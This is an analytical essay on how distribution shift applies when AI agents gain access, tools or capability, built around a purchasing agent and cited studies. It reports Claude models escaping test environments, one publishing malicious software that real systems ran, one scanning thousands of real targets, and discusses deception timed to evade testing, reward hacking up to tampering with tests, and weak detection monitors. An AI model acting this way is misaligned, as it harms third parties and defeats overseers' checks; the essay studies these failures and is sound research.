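"What the policy can observe" is still ambiguous. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) distinguish two reasons why a language model may lack a relevant variable. The variable may be outside the text, such as a fact about the person who wrote it. Or it may be in the text, where a human reader could see it, but be lost when the model turns the text into numbers. In either case, a shift that would be a covariate shift if the model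 had the variable may not be one without it.

Lin and colleagues paired problems from high school math competitions with altered versions. The easy set had superficial changes, such as different numbers, while the hard set changed the underlying logic. The researchers used GPT-4.1's results on the original problems to estimate its performance on the altered ones, with a method that includes importance weighting. The estimate was too high for both sets, especially the hard one. When they computed the weights with smaller, older language models, the hard problems looked almost the same as the originals, so weighting could correct very little, even though the difference was large for GPT-4.1 itself.

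Suppose the payment provider emails the purchasing agent that spending limits no longer apply, and the agent's policy ignores the email. This is a covariate shift if X is what the policy receives, and the agent has failed to use its input, as the CoinRun agent failed to use the coin's position. It is a concept shift if X is what the policy represents.

The first choice is better for classifying the shift, because developers can use it to determine whether they need to send the agent more information or train it to use what it has. The second is better for predicting behavior, because an agent that doesn't represent the email will act as if it had never arrived. Unchanged behavior after a gain in power is therefore not enough to establish a concept shift.

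In the Claude incidents, evidence about the real situation arrived during the runs. The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test environments* reports that three models handled such evidence differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that it was dealing with a real system. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It never stopped on its own.
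- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it. Its reasoning had concluded that publishing the package would not be okay, but then decided that it was still in a simulation. One of its grounds was that the date was in 2026.
- An internal research model stopped itself, after it had scanned roughly 9,000 real targets.

At the start of each run, the models received the same instructions they would have received in a real simulation, so the hidden internet connection amounted to a concept shift. As evidence accumulated, their inputs came to differ from those of a simulation, and the correct action given those inputs was to stop. From then on the shift was closer to a covariate shift, and missing information no longer fully explains the failures. Anthropic's first public account, quoted by Willison (2026), attributes the attacks to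 a "false belief that all accessible entities were intended to be in-scope". This explanation fits Mythos 5 better than the two runs in which Opus 4.7 apparently carried on without that belief.

### More occasions to refuse

A gain in power can also be a label shift, if it makes requests that the agent should refuse more common. Few fraudsters will bother with an agent that can only look up prices, but many more may try to trick one that can sign contracts. Suppose a cue, such as an urgent request to pay into a new bank account, appears in 80% of dangerous requests and 10% of harmless ones. If there are more fraudsters but they write as they always have, the proportion of requests that are dangerous, P(Y), changes, while the rate at which the cue appears in each kind of request, P(X|Y), stays the same.

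Let p be the base rate, which is the share of all requests that are dangerous. By Bayes' rule,

P(dangerous | cue) = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p)).

| Base rate of danger | Requests with the cue | Chance of danger with the cue | Chance of danger without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.7% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 24% | 67% | 5.3% |

If the agent should refuse whenever danger is more likely than not, it should accept a request with the cue at the low base rate and refuse it at the high one. The right answer changes from accepting to refusing when the base rate passes about 11%. A company that fears fraud more than delay would want the agent to start refusing at a lower base rate. An agent that still assumes a base rate of 1% when the true rate is the high one will accept requests with the cue, even though two-thirds of them are dangerous.

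As with the symptom in the two clinics, the right answer to the same observation has changed. But the share of requests with the cue also rises from 10.7% to 24%, so an input monitor could detect this change, unlike change B.

#### Estimating the new base rate

The company can estimate the new base rate without labeling any new requests. If 24% of them have the cue, the standard correction gives

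(0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 20%.

González and colleagues tested methods of this kind by estimating the share of positive reviews on Amazon. When that share differed from the share in the training data by 80 percentage points, counting the reviews the classifier labeled positive gave an average error of about 36 points. A method that alternates between re-estimating the base rate and correcting the classifier's probabilities had an average error of three to five points. None of the methods they tested was robust to every kind of shift.

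The choice of variables causes less trouble here than for covariate shift. Tasche notes that a label shift remains a label shift when the inputs lose information. The company can keep one cue from each request and ignore the rest, and the calculation still works, though less precisely.

However, the correction can be wrong if the classes are too broad. Suppose the agent's new power attracts a second, more patient kind of fraudster, who uses the cue only 30% of the time and soon accounts for half of all dangerous requests. The cue then appears in 55% of dangerous requests instead of 80%. If the true base rate is 20%, 19% of all requests have the cue, and the correction gives (0.19 − 0.10) / 0.70, or about 13%. The company would underestimate the base rate by about a third.

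González and colleagues describe the same problem in plankton counts, where researchers group many species into a few large classes. If one species multiplies, the typical member of its class changes. Counting the species separately would turn this back into an ordinary label shift. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, consider a hidden subgroup that influences every observed variable, so that neither the covariate shift nor the label shift assumption holds. They show that the best predictor can still be found using extra variables recorded in the training data. To do this, the company would presumably need training examples of both kinds of fraudster.

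Change B itself is not a label shift, because it changes which inputs are typical of each correct answer. Asking first is never the correct answer for the $2,000 printer in training, but it always is afterward.

### Choosing a remedy

If a company changes its rules, it needs new labels for its agent. Correcting the base rate, which fixes a label shift, would not help. González and colleagues consider concept shift the hardest type, because no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the right answers.

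More of the old examples can even increase the error. In *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn analyze linear models whose true weights change after training. In the simplest case, a single input with variance 1 has a true weight of 1 in training and k later. A model with unlimited training data learns a weight of 1, so its average squared error later is (1 − k)². A model with no data always predicts zero, so its error is k². Training therefore helps only if k is above one half. If k is 0.3, for example, the trained model's error is 0.49 and the untrained model's is 0.09.

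Nguyen and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to solve such problems from examples in the prompt, and they found the same pattern. Under strong concept shift, more examples made the predictions worse.

The printer order works the same way. While the limit holds, an agent that chooses at random pays $3 on average and a well-trained agent pays $1. After the silent change, the random agent pays $102.50 on average and the well-trained agent pays $200. A long record of correct submissions under the old limit is no evidence that submitting is still right.

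If the agent's power is hidden and the company's rules are the same, the natural remedy is to tell the agent its limit as a new input. Cai and colleagues note that collecting one more variable often costs less than collecting enough data to train a new model. Their model could learn the effect of education from West Virginia alone because people there differ in education. But if the purchasing agent had the same limit throughout training, adding it to the input only turns the concept shift into a covariate shift outside the support. The company would also have to vary the limit in training, perhaps with simulated payments, so that the agent can learn what to do without a limit.

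A company may notice its losses before it knows which remedy it needs. A method from Cai and colleagues can help narrow this down by comparing the model's errors before and after the shift on inputs that are common in both periods. Any increase in error on these inputs comes from a change in the correct answers, and the method attributes the rest of the increase to changes in the mix of inputs. In change B the inputs stay the same, so the whole increase of $199 per order comes from changed answers.

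The method requires someone to check a sample of later orders for mistakes. Even then, it can't tell a hidden change in the limit from a new company rule, because both change the answers to familiar inputs. To find out whether the agent needs a new input or new labels, the company has to check its payment settings and ask its managers what they now want.

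## New actions, longer tasks and higher stakes

The kinds of shift defined for classifiers cover changes A and B to the purchasing agent's spending limit. They fit change C less well, because the new tool lets the agent sign contracts, which it couldn't do in training. New access can also make an agent's tasks longer or its mistakes more serious without changing the inputs or the correct outputs.

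### What varies in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning have their own classification. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a family of related environments as a contextual MDP. This is an MDP with an extra variable, the context, which determines which member of the family the agent is in. In a video game, the context might be the number that generates a level. It stays the same throughout an episode, meaning one run of a task. Training uses one set of contexts and testing uses another. The context can affect four things, and most gains in access fit under one of them:

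| What the context changes | Example for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Initial state | It starts each month with more money |
| Dynamics (transition probabilities) | Large orders go through without review |
| Observations | It can see how much stock each supplier has |
| Reward | A correct order is worth more to the company |

These categories don't map one-to-one onto covariate shift and concept shift, because the kind of shift again depends on whether the agent can observe what has changed. New dynamics can cause a concept shift if the context is hidden, as when someone swaps a game's left and right buttons without telling the player. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) confirms that when environments vary in this way, optimal behavior requires information about the context.

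A survey by Kirk and colleagues listed 55 environments for testing generalization. Of these, 42 varied the initial state, only 19 varied the dynamics, and one varied the dynamics alone. Researchers at the time therefore had the fewest tests for changes in dynamics, the category that best describes a lifted restriction.

The table has no place for a new action. Kirk and colleagues define the context as determining everything about the environment "apart from the action space, which we assume is fixed". Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025) mention in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* that the set of actions could depend on the context, but they also keep it fixed. They prove that, under smoothness conditions, the value of each action changes only slightly if the dynamics and rewards change slightly. This result doesn't help with a new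 action, which had no previous value.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) note in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* that researchers have studied problems with actions less than problems with observations. Their section on uncertain actions covers cases where a fault or an attacker changes the action an agent has chosen, such as a weak motor that turns a wheel less than it should.

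### A new action

Suppose the purchasing agent's policy is a network with one output each for ordering, asking and declining. After the company adds the contract tool, the network still has only those three outputs, so it can't choose to sign. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019) point out in *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* that the parameters of such a policy are closely tied to the number of actions, so it is unclear how to adapt them to a new action. The trivial solution is to ignore the new action, but then the agent behaves exactly as before, even where signing is now the right choice.

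We could call this a concept shift by adding "sign" to the list of possible outputs after the fact, with a probability of zero in training. But the usual remedy for concept shift is to retrain on new labels, and that won't be enough here because the network has no output for "sign", so the company also has to change the network.

A language model doesn't have this problem. It writes its actions as text, and it usually gets a list of its tools as text too. Before the company adds a tool for signing contracts, the model can already write the command to sign one, but no software will carry it out. When the company adds the tool, the tool's description is a new input to the same policy. If, given that description, the designers would always have given the same answer about when to sign, the same gain in access is a covariate shift for the language model.

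Earlier work has treated the available actions as part of the input. *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) studies agents whose available actions vary at random, such as a system that can show only the advertisements whose budgets haven't run out. Adding the set of available actions to the state turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP. However, these actions all come from a fixed list. Chandak and colleagues consider actions that were on no list in training, and they note that adding the available actions to the state would then make the set of states itself change over time. For a language model, a new tool's description can likewise be outside the support of the training distribution.

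A new action can also change what is correct before the agent can use it. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, an agent can stay in its current state for a reward of 1/2 or go to a second state for the same reward. In the second state, it can always return for no reward, and with probability p it also has an action that returns it for a reward of 1. Going is better than staying only if p is above 1/2. If p rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the agent should start to go, although nothing has changed in the state where it makes that choice. For an agent that doesn't know p, this is a concept shift.

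#### How well agents use new actions

If new actions can be completely arbitrary, Chandak and colleagues see "very little hope" of using past experience. They therefore assume that similar actions have similar effects. The best policy with the current actions then falls short of the best policy with every possible action by at most

γρεR / (1 − γ)²

Here ρ is how quickly effects change as actions become less similar, ε is how widely spaced the available actions are, and R is the largest possible reward per step. With ρ = 1, ε = 0.1 and R = 1, the bound is 0.2 at a discount factor of 0.5 and 9 at 0.9. At 0.99 it is 990, which is uninformative because every policy's total discounted reward lies between −100 and 100. The bound is therefore most useful when the agent cares mainly about the near future and the new action resembles an old one. It is less useful for something like a tool for signing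 contracts, which is valuable because the agent had nothing like it before.

Experiments show that some transfer to new actions is possible. Jain, Szot and Lim (2020), in *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to solve physics puzzles by placing tools that steer a ball toward a goal. A separate network first converted observations of how a test ball moved around each tool into a list of numbers describing the tool's behavior. The policy used these numbers to score each available tool, so it could also score tools it had never used.

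The agents' success fell gradually as the new tools became less like the old ones. Agents trained with tools that included trampolines and cannons still had reasonable success with other types, such as fans and conveyor belts. An ordinary policy with a fresh output layer needed over a million more training steps to do as well on one of the puzzles. The agents did better in training when every tool was always available, but they generalized better when each training episode offered a random selection.

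Language models don't always read a tool's description carefully. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained one copy of a small language model to imitate correct examples of tool use and trained another by reinforcement learning. They then gave both copies a new tool that did the work of several old ones. The copy trained by reinforcement learning adapted better, completing its tasks with the fewest calls. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) reports that a model trained only on correct examples preferred tools that resembled familiar ones.

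In another test, Lv and colleagues kept the name of a familiar tool but rewrote its description to forbid its use. The imitation-trained copy often called the tool anyway. Its accuracy was about 50 percentage points lower than with the original tools, compared with a drop of about 30 points for the model before imitation training. Adding examples with altered tools and unexpected results to the training reduced the drop to about 4 points. This test withdraws a permission instead of granting one, but it shows that a model can be told what access it has and still act on an old habit. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI agents, also concludes that using unfamiliar tools depends on understanding their documentation.

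New tools can disrupt old tasks too. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports how often agents called irrelevant tools from other domains when they had access to them. On Tau2-Bench, a customer service test, about 40% of calls went to these tools, compared with only about 5% on SWE-Bench, a software repair test.

All these studies measured whether agents completed their tasks. An agent could learn to use the contract tool competently and still sign contracts that its company doesn't want, so good results here don't rule out goal misgeneralization.

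### Longer tasks

With the contract tool, the agent's typical job might grow from 10 steps to 200, because it now has to manage deliveries for a year. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of a serious error at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, for the short job and 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%, for the long one. The agent would need an error rate of about 0.05% per step to bring the long job's risk down to 10%.

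If each step looks like the steps in training and has the same correct action, there has been no distribution shift. The agent is as reliable at each step as before, but much less likely to finish the longer job without a serious error. If we instead count a whole job as one input, a 200-step job is a new input and the change is a covariate shift. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first explains why testing single steps would reveal no problem.

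The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent. An agent that gets every step wrong in 1% of its jobs and no steps wrong in the rest also has an average error rate of 1% per step, but its chance of at least one error is 1% however long the job is.

Errors can also make later errors more likely. Lv and colleagues point out that an agent's history is part of its input, so a mistake can affect all later decisions. For example, an agent's error rate might rise from 1% to 10% after its first error because it then relies on a false record of what it has done.

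| Length of job | Chance of at least one error | Expected errors if independent | Expected errors if the rate rises to 10% | Share of steps that follow an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 9.6% | 0.1 | 0.14 | 4% |
| 200 steps | 87% | 2 | 12.2 | 57% |

The two kinds of agent are hard to tell apart in the short job, but in the long job one makes six times as many errors as the other. At the level of single steps, this is an ordinary covariate shift, because histories that contain an error were rare and have become common. The developers could have found the 10% error rate by testing those histories separately, as with the rare questions in the toy example.

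### Access that an agent acquires for itself

An agent can also change its later inputs by gaining access. Suppose the purchasing agent applies to suppliers for credit, which is a normal part of the job. Each approval lets it place larger orders, and it starts to receive offers from lenders that it never encountered in training. The company hasn't changed the agent or its permissions. Machine-learning researchers call this auto-induced shift because the system's own actions change its inputs.

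In a contextual MDP, the context is fixed until the episode ends, so an agent that obtains credit halfway through has reached new states of the same environment, not a new context. It would have reached them in training too if the episodes had been long enough and the simulated suppliers had granted credit. If the designers' standard is the same, this is a covariate shift. A tester who examined each credit application on its own might see nothing unusual, although together the applications give the agent far more money to spend than anyone intended.

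Other people may also adapt to the agent. In performative prediction, a prediction affects the outcome it is about, as when the lender's preference for Oxford shoes led everyone to wear them. If suppliers learn that the agent always accepts their first offer, they will raise their prices. The message "this is our best price" may then change from a reason to accept into a reason to bargain, which would be a concept shift caused by the agent's own behavior.

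### Higher stakes

A gain in power can make the same mistake more expensive. Suppose an agent orders fuses and picks the wrong one 1% of the time. The company used to put them in desk lamps, where a wrong fuse costs $5 to replace. It now uses the same fuses on a production line, where a wrong one costs $5,000. The distribution of requests, P(X), and the correct answer to each request, P(Y|X), are the same as before, and the agent makes mistakes just as often. Only the loss, which is the cost of each error, has changed, and this raises the expected cost per order from 5 cents to $50.

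Higher costs also change the correct action if they make a safer option worth paying for, as with the $2,000 printer. Suppose the agent can pay $5 per question to ask a technician who always knows the right fuse.

| Cost of a wrong fuse | Expected cost of ordering directly | Cost of asking | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0.05 | $5 | Order |
| $400 | $4 | $5 | Order |
| $5,000 | $50 | $5 | Ask |

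The correct action changes from ordering directly to asking first when ordering the wrong fuse would cost the company more than $500. As before, this is a concept shift only if the company doesn't tell the agent about the production line. If the cost of asking rose by the same factor as the cost of a mistake, the agent should still order directly. The threshold also depends on the agent's reliability, since an agent that never made mistakes would have no reason to ask.

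The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Developers then care only about average behavior over a period long enough to collect new data and retrain. The desk lamps are a low-stakes setting because the company can wait for complaints, correct the labels and retrain the agent, and even a concept shift does little harm in the meantime. In a high-stakes setting, one or a few decisions can do unacceptable damage before retraining could help. Moving the fuses to the production line can take the agent from a low-stakes setting to a high-stakes one without any distribution shift.

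Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about language models in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*. People can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, but an agent with access to a financial account may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse. They argue this without measuring it. They propose stricter safeguards for healthcare and other uses where the harm would be irreversible than for scheduling meetings.

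Tests that report only the average error can miss all of this. Suppose two agents each make 1,000 decisions, of which 990 are orders for pens and 10 are contracts. The first gets ten pen orders wrong, at $10 each, and the second gets all ten contracts wrong, at $50,000 each. Both have an error rate of 1%, but the first agent's errors cost $100 in total and the second's cost $500,000. To tell them apart, a tester has to weight each error by its cost. To detect errors that build up over a long job, the tester also has to run the job to the end.

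## Capability gains that change the model itself

In change D, the company trains the purchasing agent's model further without changing the agent's limit, tools or messages. A distribution shift is a difference between two sets of data for one fixed model, so changing the model is not a distribution shift of any kind.

When the company raises the limit (change A), the policy still answers every old request as it did before, so rerunning the old tests will produce the same results, apart from chance. After change D, the same tests can produce different results. For example, the old agent placed a $900 purchase as one order and left it for a manager to review, while the new agent splits it into two orders. The request, the limit and the company's standard have not changed, and nothing in the old agent's record indicated that the new agent would do this.

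### Rerunning old tests

If the model and the mix of inputs both change, the increase in the error rate has two parts:

Σ P_old(x) [err_new(x) − err_old(x)] + Σ [P_new(x) − P_old(x)] err_new(x)

The company measures the first sum by running the new model on its old tests. The second sum is the effect of the new mix of inputs on the new model.

Suppose 10% of requests are large orders, which need a manager's review. The old agent mishandles 2% of small orders and 10% of large ones. The company retrains the agent. It also opens the agent to other departments, which raises the share of large orders to 50%. The new agent mishandles 1% of small orders but 40% of large ones, because it often splits them.

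| Model | Error with the old mix | Error with the new mix |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| New | 4.9% | 20.5% |

The error rate rises by 17.7 points. The new model alone would have added 2.1 points and the new mix alone 3.2, so the other 12.4 appear only because the company made both changes. A company that releases a better model and new access on the same day can't divide this part of the increase between the two changes.

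Old tests have limits even for a new model. An average can hide changes that cancel out, so comparing the two models' answers case by case is better. A test that records only whether an order went through would count both $450 orders as successes. A more capable model might also recognize an old test as a test, especially if the test was in its training data.

Further training also changes the training data against which later inputs are compared. If the company trained the new model mainly on simulated negotiations, ordinary requests for paper are rarer in its latest training than in its daily work. The new model therefore faces a covariate shift, even though the office's requests have not changed.

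### Deception, new situations and sudden gains

In online discussions, alignment researchers have distinguished three ways a system that behaved well could suddenly do something catastrophic. It might deceive its developers until they release it. It might pursue the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation, as the CoinRun agent did. Or its capabilities might suddenly increase. Each can happen without the others, but in all three the system keeps its skills more reliably than its good behavior, and developers could have little time to react.

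People in these discussions also describe two ways capabilities could jump. One is that a small change to a network can make a large difference, as in "grokking", where performance on unfamiliar examples improves sharply after relatively few further training steps. The other is that a system can learn from something other than training, such as information in its prompt. By the definitions, grokking changes the model, while learning from a prompt changes only the model's input.

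One reply to this separation is that deception can count as a kind of distribution shift. On this view, the agent is a fixed function, its memory and any random numbers it uses are inputs, and new capabilities are new options in its environment. A deceptive agent is then one whose behavior changes greatly after a tiny change in its inputs. Defenders of the separation accept this definition but think it is misleading, because they expect solutions to deception to differ from solutions to large shifts. Some methods might help with both, such as having the system consult a person before it does anything new.

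Representing new capabilities as new options works when the agent gains access to something, such as a contract tool. It works badly for gains in skill. The agent could always have split orders, so change D added no option and only made the agent likely to split them.

Deception doesn't strictly need a shift either, because a system could defect at random. If it defects once in every 10,000 tasks on average, it has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 training tasks without defecting. It will then defect about ten times in the next 100,000 tasks. This isn't a distribution shift even if the random numbers count as inputs, because the system draws more of them from the same distribution.

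### Memory as part of the state

Gunter and colleagues' analysis of MDPs requires a fixed policy. To apply it to an agent that updates itself while it works, they suggest including the contents of the agent's memory in the state, along with any network weights that the updates change. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts.) The agent then follows one fixed rule for acting on whatever its memory contains, and learning moves it to a different state.

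This fits an agent that learns from its context or keeps notes. Suppose the purchasing agent discovers that orders under $500 go through without review, writes this in a file and reads the file every morning. The model hasn't changed, and the file is one more input. A tester can give the file to a fresh copy of the agent and see what the copy does. Developers can also vary the notes during training, which gives them evidence about how the policy responds to notes in general.

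#### Changed weights

On paper, a change in the agent's weights can also be a covariate shift. We can write the agent's action as F(x, w), where F is the network's design, x is what the agent receives and w is its weights. In change D, F stays the same while w goes from w₀ to w₁. If we treat w as part of the input, change D is a covariate shift, because the correct action for a request doesn't depend on the agent's weights. The new input is outside the support, because w₁ never occurred before.

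But this label has almost no predictive value. When a fixed policy is due to get new access, developers can look for a bad disposition before granting it, because the policy already exists. After the redefinition, the only "policy" that exists in advance is the network's design, which will do almost anything given suitable weights. Nobody can test how it behaves with w₁ until training has produced w₁, and testing it then is the same as testing a new model.

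The redefinition also conflicts with the rule that X should contain only what the policy receives. The agent receives its notes as input but not its weights, which determine how it processes that input.

The number of states also grows. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, so n adjustable weights split each state into 65,536ⁿ copies (the paper prints 16ⁿ, apparently a slip). For a billion weights, the number of copies has about 4.8 billion digits. Gunter and colleagues reply that most of these states can never occur, and that developers don't have to list them for a language model because sandbox runs are enough to estimate how often it shuts down. They accept that proving an agent is near-optimal would probably be extraordinarily difficult in all but the most constrained settings.

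The redefinition regains some predictive value if behavior changes smoothly as the weights do. Developers can save and test some of the many sets of weights that training passes through. If the agent splits 1% of large orders in one saved version, 2% in the next and 3% in the third, developers might expect 4% in the fourth. The stability theorems guarantee something like this for small changes in a fixed policy's input. Developers would need experiments to find out whether they can trust such a trend as models become more capable.

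### Flawed rewards and stronger agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this with small agents in four simulated environments. The agents controlled cars in traffic, set social distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, or flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. Pan and colleagues trained each agent on a flawed "proxy" reward, then scored it by a "true" reward representing what the designers wanted.

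They built nine proxies with three types of flaw. Some gave the wrong weight to the right considerations. Others measured the same idea differently, for example by using average speed instead of commute time to measure traffic congestion. One measured the right thing over too small an area. In their main test, they varied the number of parameters in the agent's networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

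| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall in larger models? | Was the fall abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | – |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | – |
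| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on movement | No | – |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | – |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly at a certain model size while the proxy reward jumped. Pan and colleagues call these abrupt changes phase transitions and conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety. A developer who had tested only models below the critical size would have had little warning.

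#### Merging onto a highway

Their clearest example is a highway where cars from an on-ramp have to merge. The agent controls some cars, and simulated human drivers control the rest. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Smaller models learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger models stopped their own cars on the ramp, so the highway traffic never had to slow down.

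An example with invented numbers shows why this raises the proxy. Suppose 20 cars each have 10 kilometers to drive, and one of them has to merge. If it merges, all 20 travel at 80 km/h and arrive in 7.5 minutes. If it waits on the ramp, the other 19 travel at 100 km/h and arrive in 6 minutes, and the average speed across all 20 cars is 95 km/h. If the waiting car sets off after an hour and also drives at 100 km/h, the average commute is 9 minutes. Waiting therefore raises the proxy, average speed, from 80 to 95 km/h, but lengthens the average commute from 7.5 to 9 minutes.

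The road, the rules and the proxy were the same for every model, so this difference in behavior comes from the model, not from new situations. It also isn't goal misgeneralization, because the agent learned to do what was rewarded. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was right but the agent learned a different goal. An engineer who ran each new model on the old road would have found the problem by measuring commute times, but not by measuring average speed, which would have improved.

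#### Other forms of capability

Model size is a crude measure of capability, so Pan and colleagues also varied training time, control over actions, and the quality of the agent's information. In Riverraid, they trained an agent for longer on a proxy reward that put too little weight on smooth movement. The true reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell. With finer control over acceleration, the traffic agent earned about the same proxy reward but a lower true reward. More testing gave the COVID agent better information about infections, but this had no clear effect on its proxy reward and slightly lowered its true reward.

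Precise controls and better information change what an agent can do or observe, so they are gains in access as defined here. Only longer training and larger networks resemble change D.

Some of the five failures depend on whose preferences define the true reward. In the COVID simulation, the larger model imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive care use and average restrictions low. It did worse only because the true reward included the political damage from imposing restrictions before people could see a reason for them. In the diabetes simulation, the larger model gave more insulin and reduced the patient's health risk, but the treatment cost more. A patient with good insurance might still prefer that treatment.

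More capability sometimes raised the true reward. In Riverraid, agents penalized for shooting were supposed to survive while firing as little as possible, and their true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger models steered better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, although some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

#### What the experiments can show about change D

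Pan and colleagues tested model size by training a separate policy at each size rather than enlarging one policy, and no policy changed its behavior after deployment. Their results therefore concern what training on a flawed reward produces at different sizes. The Riverraid agent with extra training comes closest to change D, but it too was trained on the flawed reward from the beginning. If the company's further training uses a better reward than before, these results give no reason to expect a decline.

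They also found that, in most of the environments they examined, the proxy and the true reward had a clear positive correlation across an agent's runs, even in cases where optimizing the proxy lowered the true reward. The correlation depends on which states the agent visits. It was weaker for fully trained agents than for agents less than 1% of the way through training, because a new policy visits new states. A change in the model can therefore change its inputs.

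They tried to catch such failures without access to the true reward by comparing each policy with a smaller one that people had checked. At intervals during a run, they measured how differently the two policies would act in the same state. This is similar to rerunning tests, since it holds the situation fixed and varies the model. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 88% on the COVID policies but 57% on the traffic policies whose proxy covered only the area near the merge. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task. A more skilled agent should act differently from a less skilled one, so a difference in behavior alone is a poor sign of danger.

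#### Reward models as the fixed part

Later work moved from small agents to language models, whose reward often comes from another model trained to predict human ratings. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey this research in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* and hypothesize about why reward hacking gets worse as models improve. Any practical reward compresses many human concerns into one score, so very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can get the same score. Training then pushes the model toward whichever high-scoring answer is easiest to produce.

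Some researchers describe an escalation as capability grows. A model may begin by padding its answers or agreeing with the user, then invent reasoning to support a guess, then exploit weaknesses in the judge that scores it, and finally tamper with the tests themselves. They also cite evidence that models trained on harmless-looking shortcuts can deceive people in other tasks. The sequence organizes many separate findings, and it doesn't establish that any one model goes through the stages in order.

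Wang and colleagues note that strong training pushes a model toward outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are unreliable. By the definitions, change D then involves a covariate shift for the reward model, because the reward model is fixed and its inputs have changed, but the correct score for each answer has not. A gain in capability can therefore be a distribution shift for the reward model even when it is not one for the agent, and the developers may need to retrain the reward model first.

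### A fixed reward and increasing optimization

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a theorem about the same danger. A designer has a true reward r*, which assigns a value between −1 and 1 to every possible outcome. The agent receives a proxy r̂, learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards are "consequentialist", meaning they depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

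Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baseline agents. The first knows nothing and is useless but mostly harmless, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there. The second knows its environment perfectly but optimizes an arbitrary reward, and may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They assume that the second does much worse than the first, and they call a result catastrophic if its value is below a threshold V† between the values of these two baselines.

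They show that avoiding catastrophe requires the proxy to contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1/p) × D(V† ‖ q)

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a fully informed agent could bring about any one particular outcome. The number q is slightly above the value of optimizing an arbitrary reward, and D measures how far apart two probabilities are:

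D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

To see where 1/p comes from, imagine a million restaurant menus on which nearly every dish is poisonous. The agent will receive one menu and order the dish the proxy ranks highest. The designer has to write the proxy without knowing which menu the agent will get, so the proxy must rank a safe dish first on most of the million menus, and each of those menus adds to the information the designer needs.

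#### How large the bound is

The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. With V† = 0.5, the bound works out as follows:

| q | p | Information required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.3 bits |
| 0.01 | One in a million | 0.3 megabytes |
| 0.01 | One in a trillion | 0.3 terabytes |

The requirement in the second row is about the size of a small photograph, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues think real cases require far more data. For an agent that maintains a company's software, an outcome is a whole future of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one such outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of safe outcomes as alternatives.

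The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good teaches the agent nothing about any other. This is a very strong assumption, much like the random draw of goals that Thorstad criticized in Krakovna and Kramar's theorem. A second version of the theorem allows groups of similar outcomes to share a value, and p becomes the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would still be tiny, because if one outcome in a group is out of reach, similar ones probably are too. But a group such as "the power stays on and nobody gets hurt" might be large enough that a capable agent could almost always reach some part of it. Then p would be close to 1, and the bound would shrink to a few bits.

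#### More optimization with the same reward

Their third theorem is the closest to change D, because it holds the environment and the proxy fixed and varies only how strongly the agent optimizes. The agent chooses a probability for each policy so as to maximize

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from an uninformed starting point)

A larger λ means more optimization. The theorem states that, however little information the designer provides, some proxy and some λ will make the agent do better than an uninformed one. It requires only that some of the best uninformed policies are in fact better than others.

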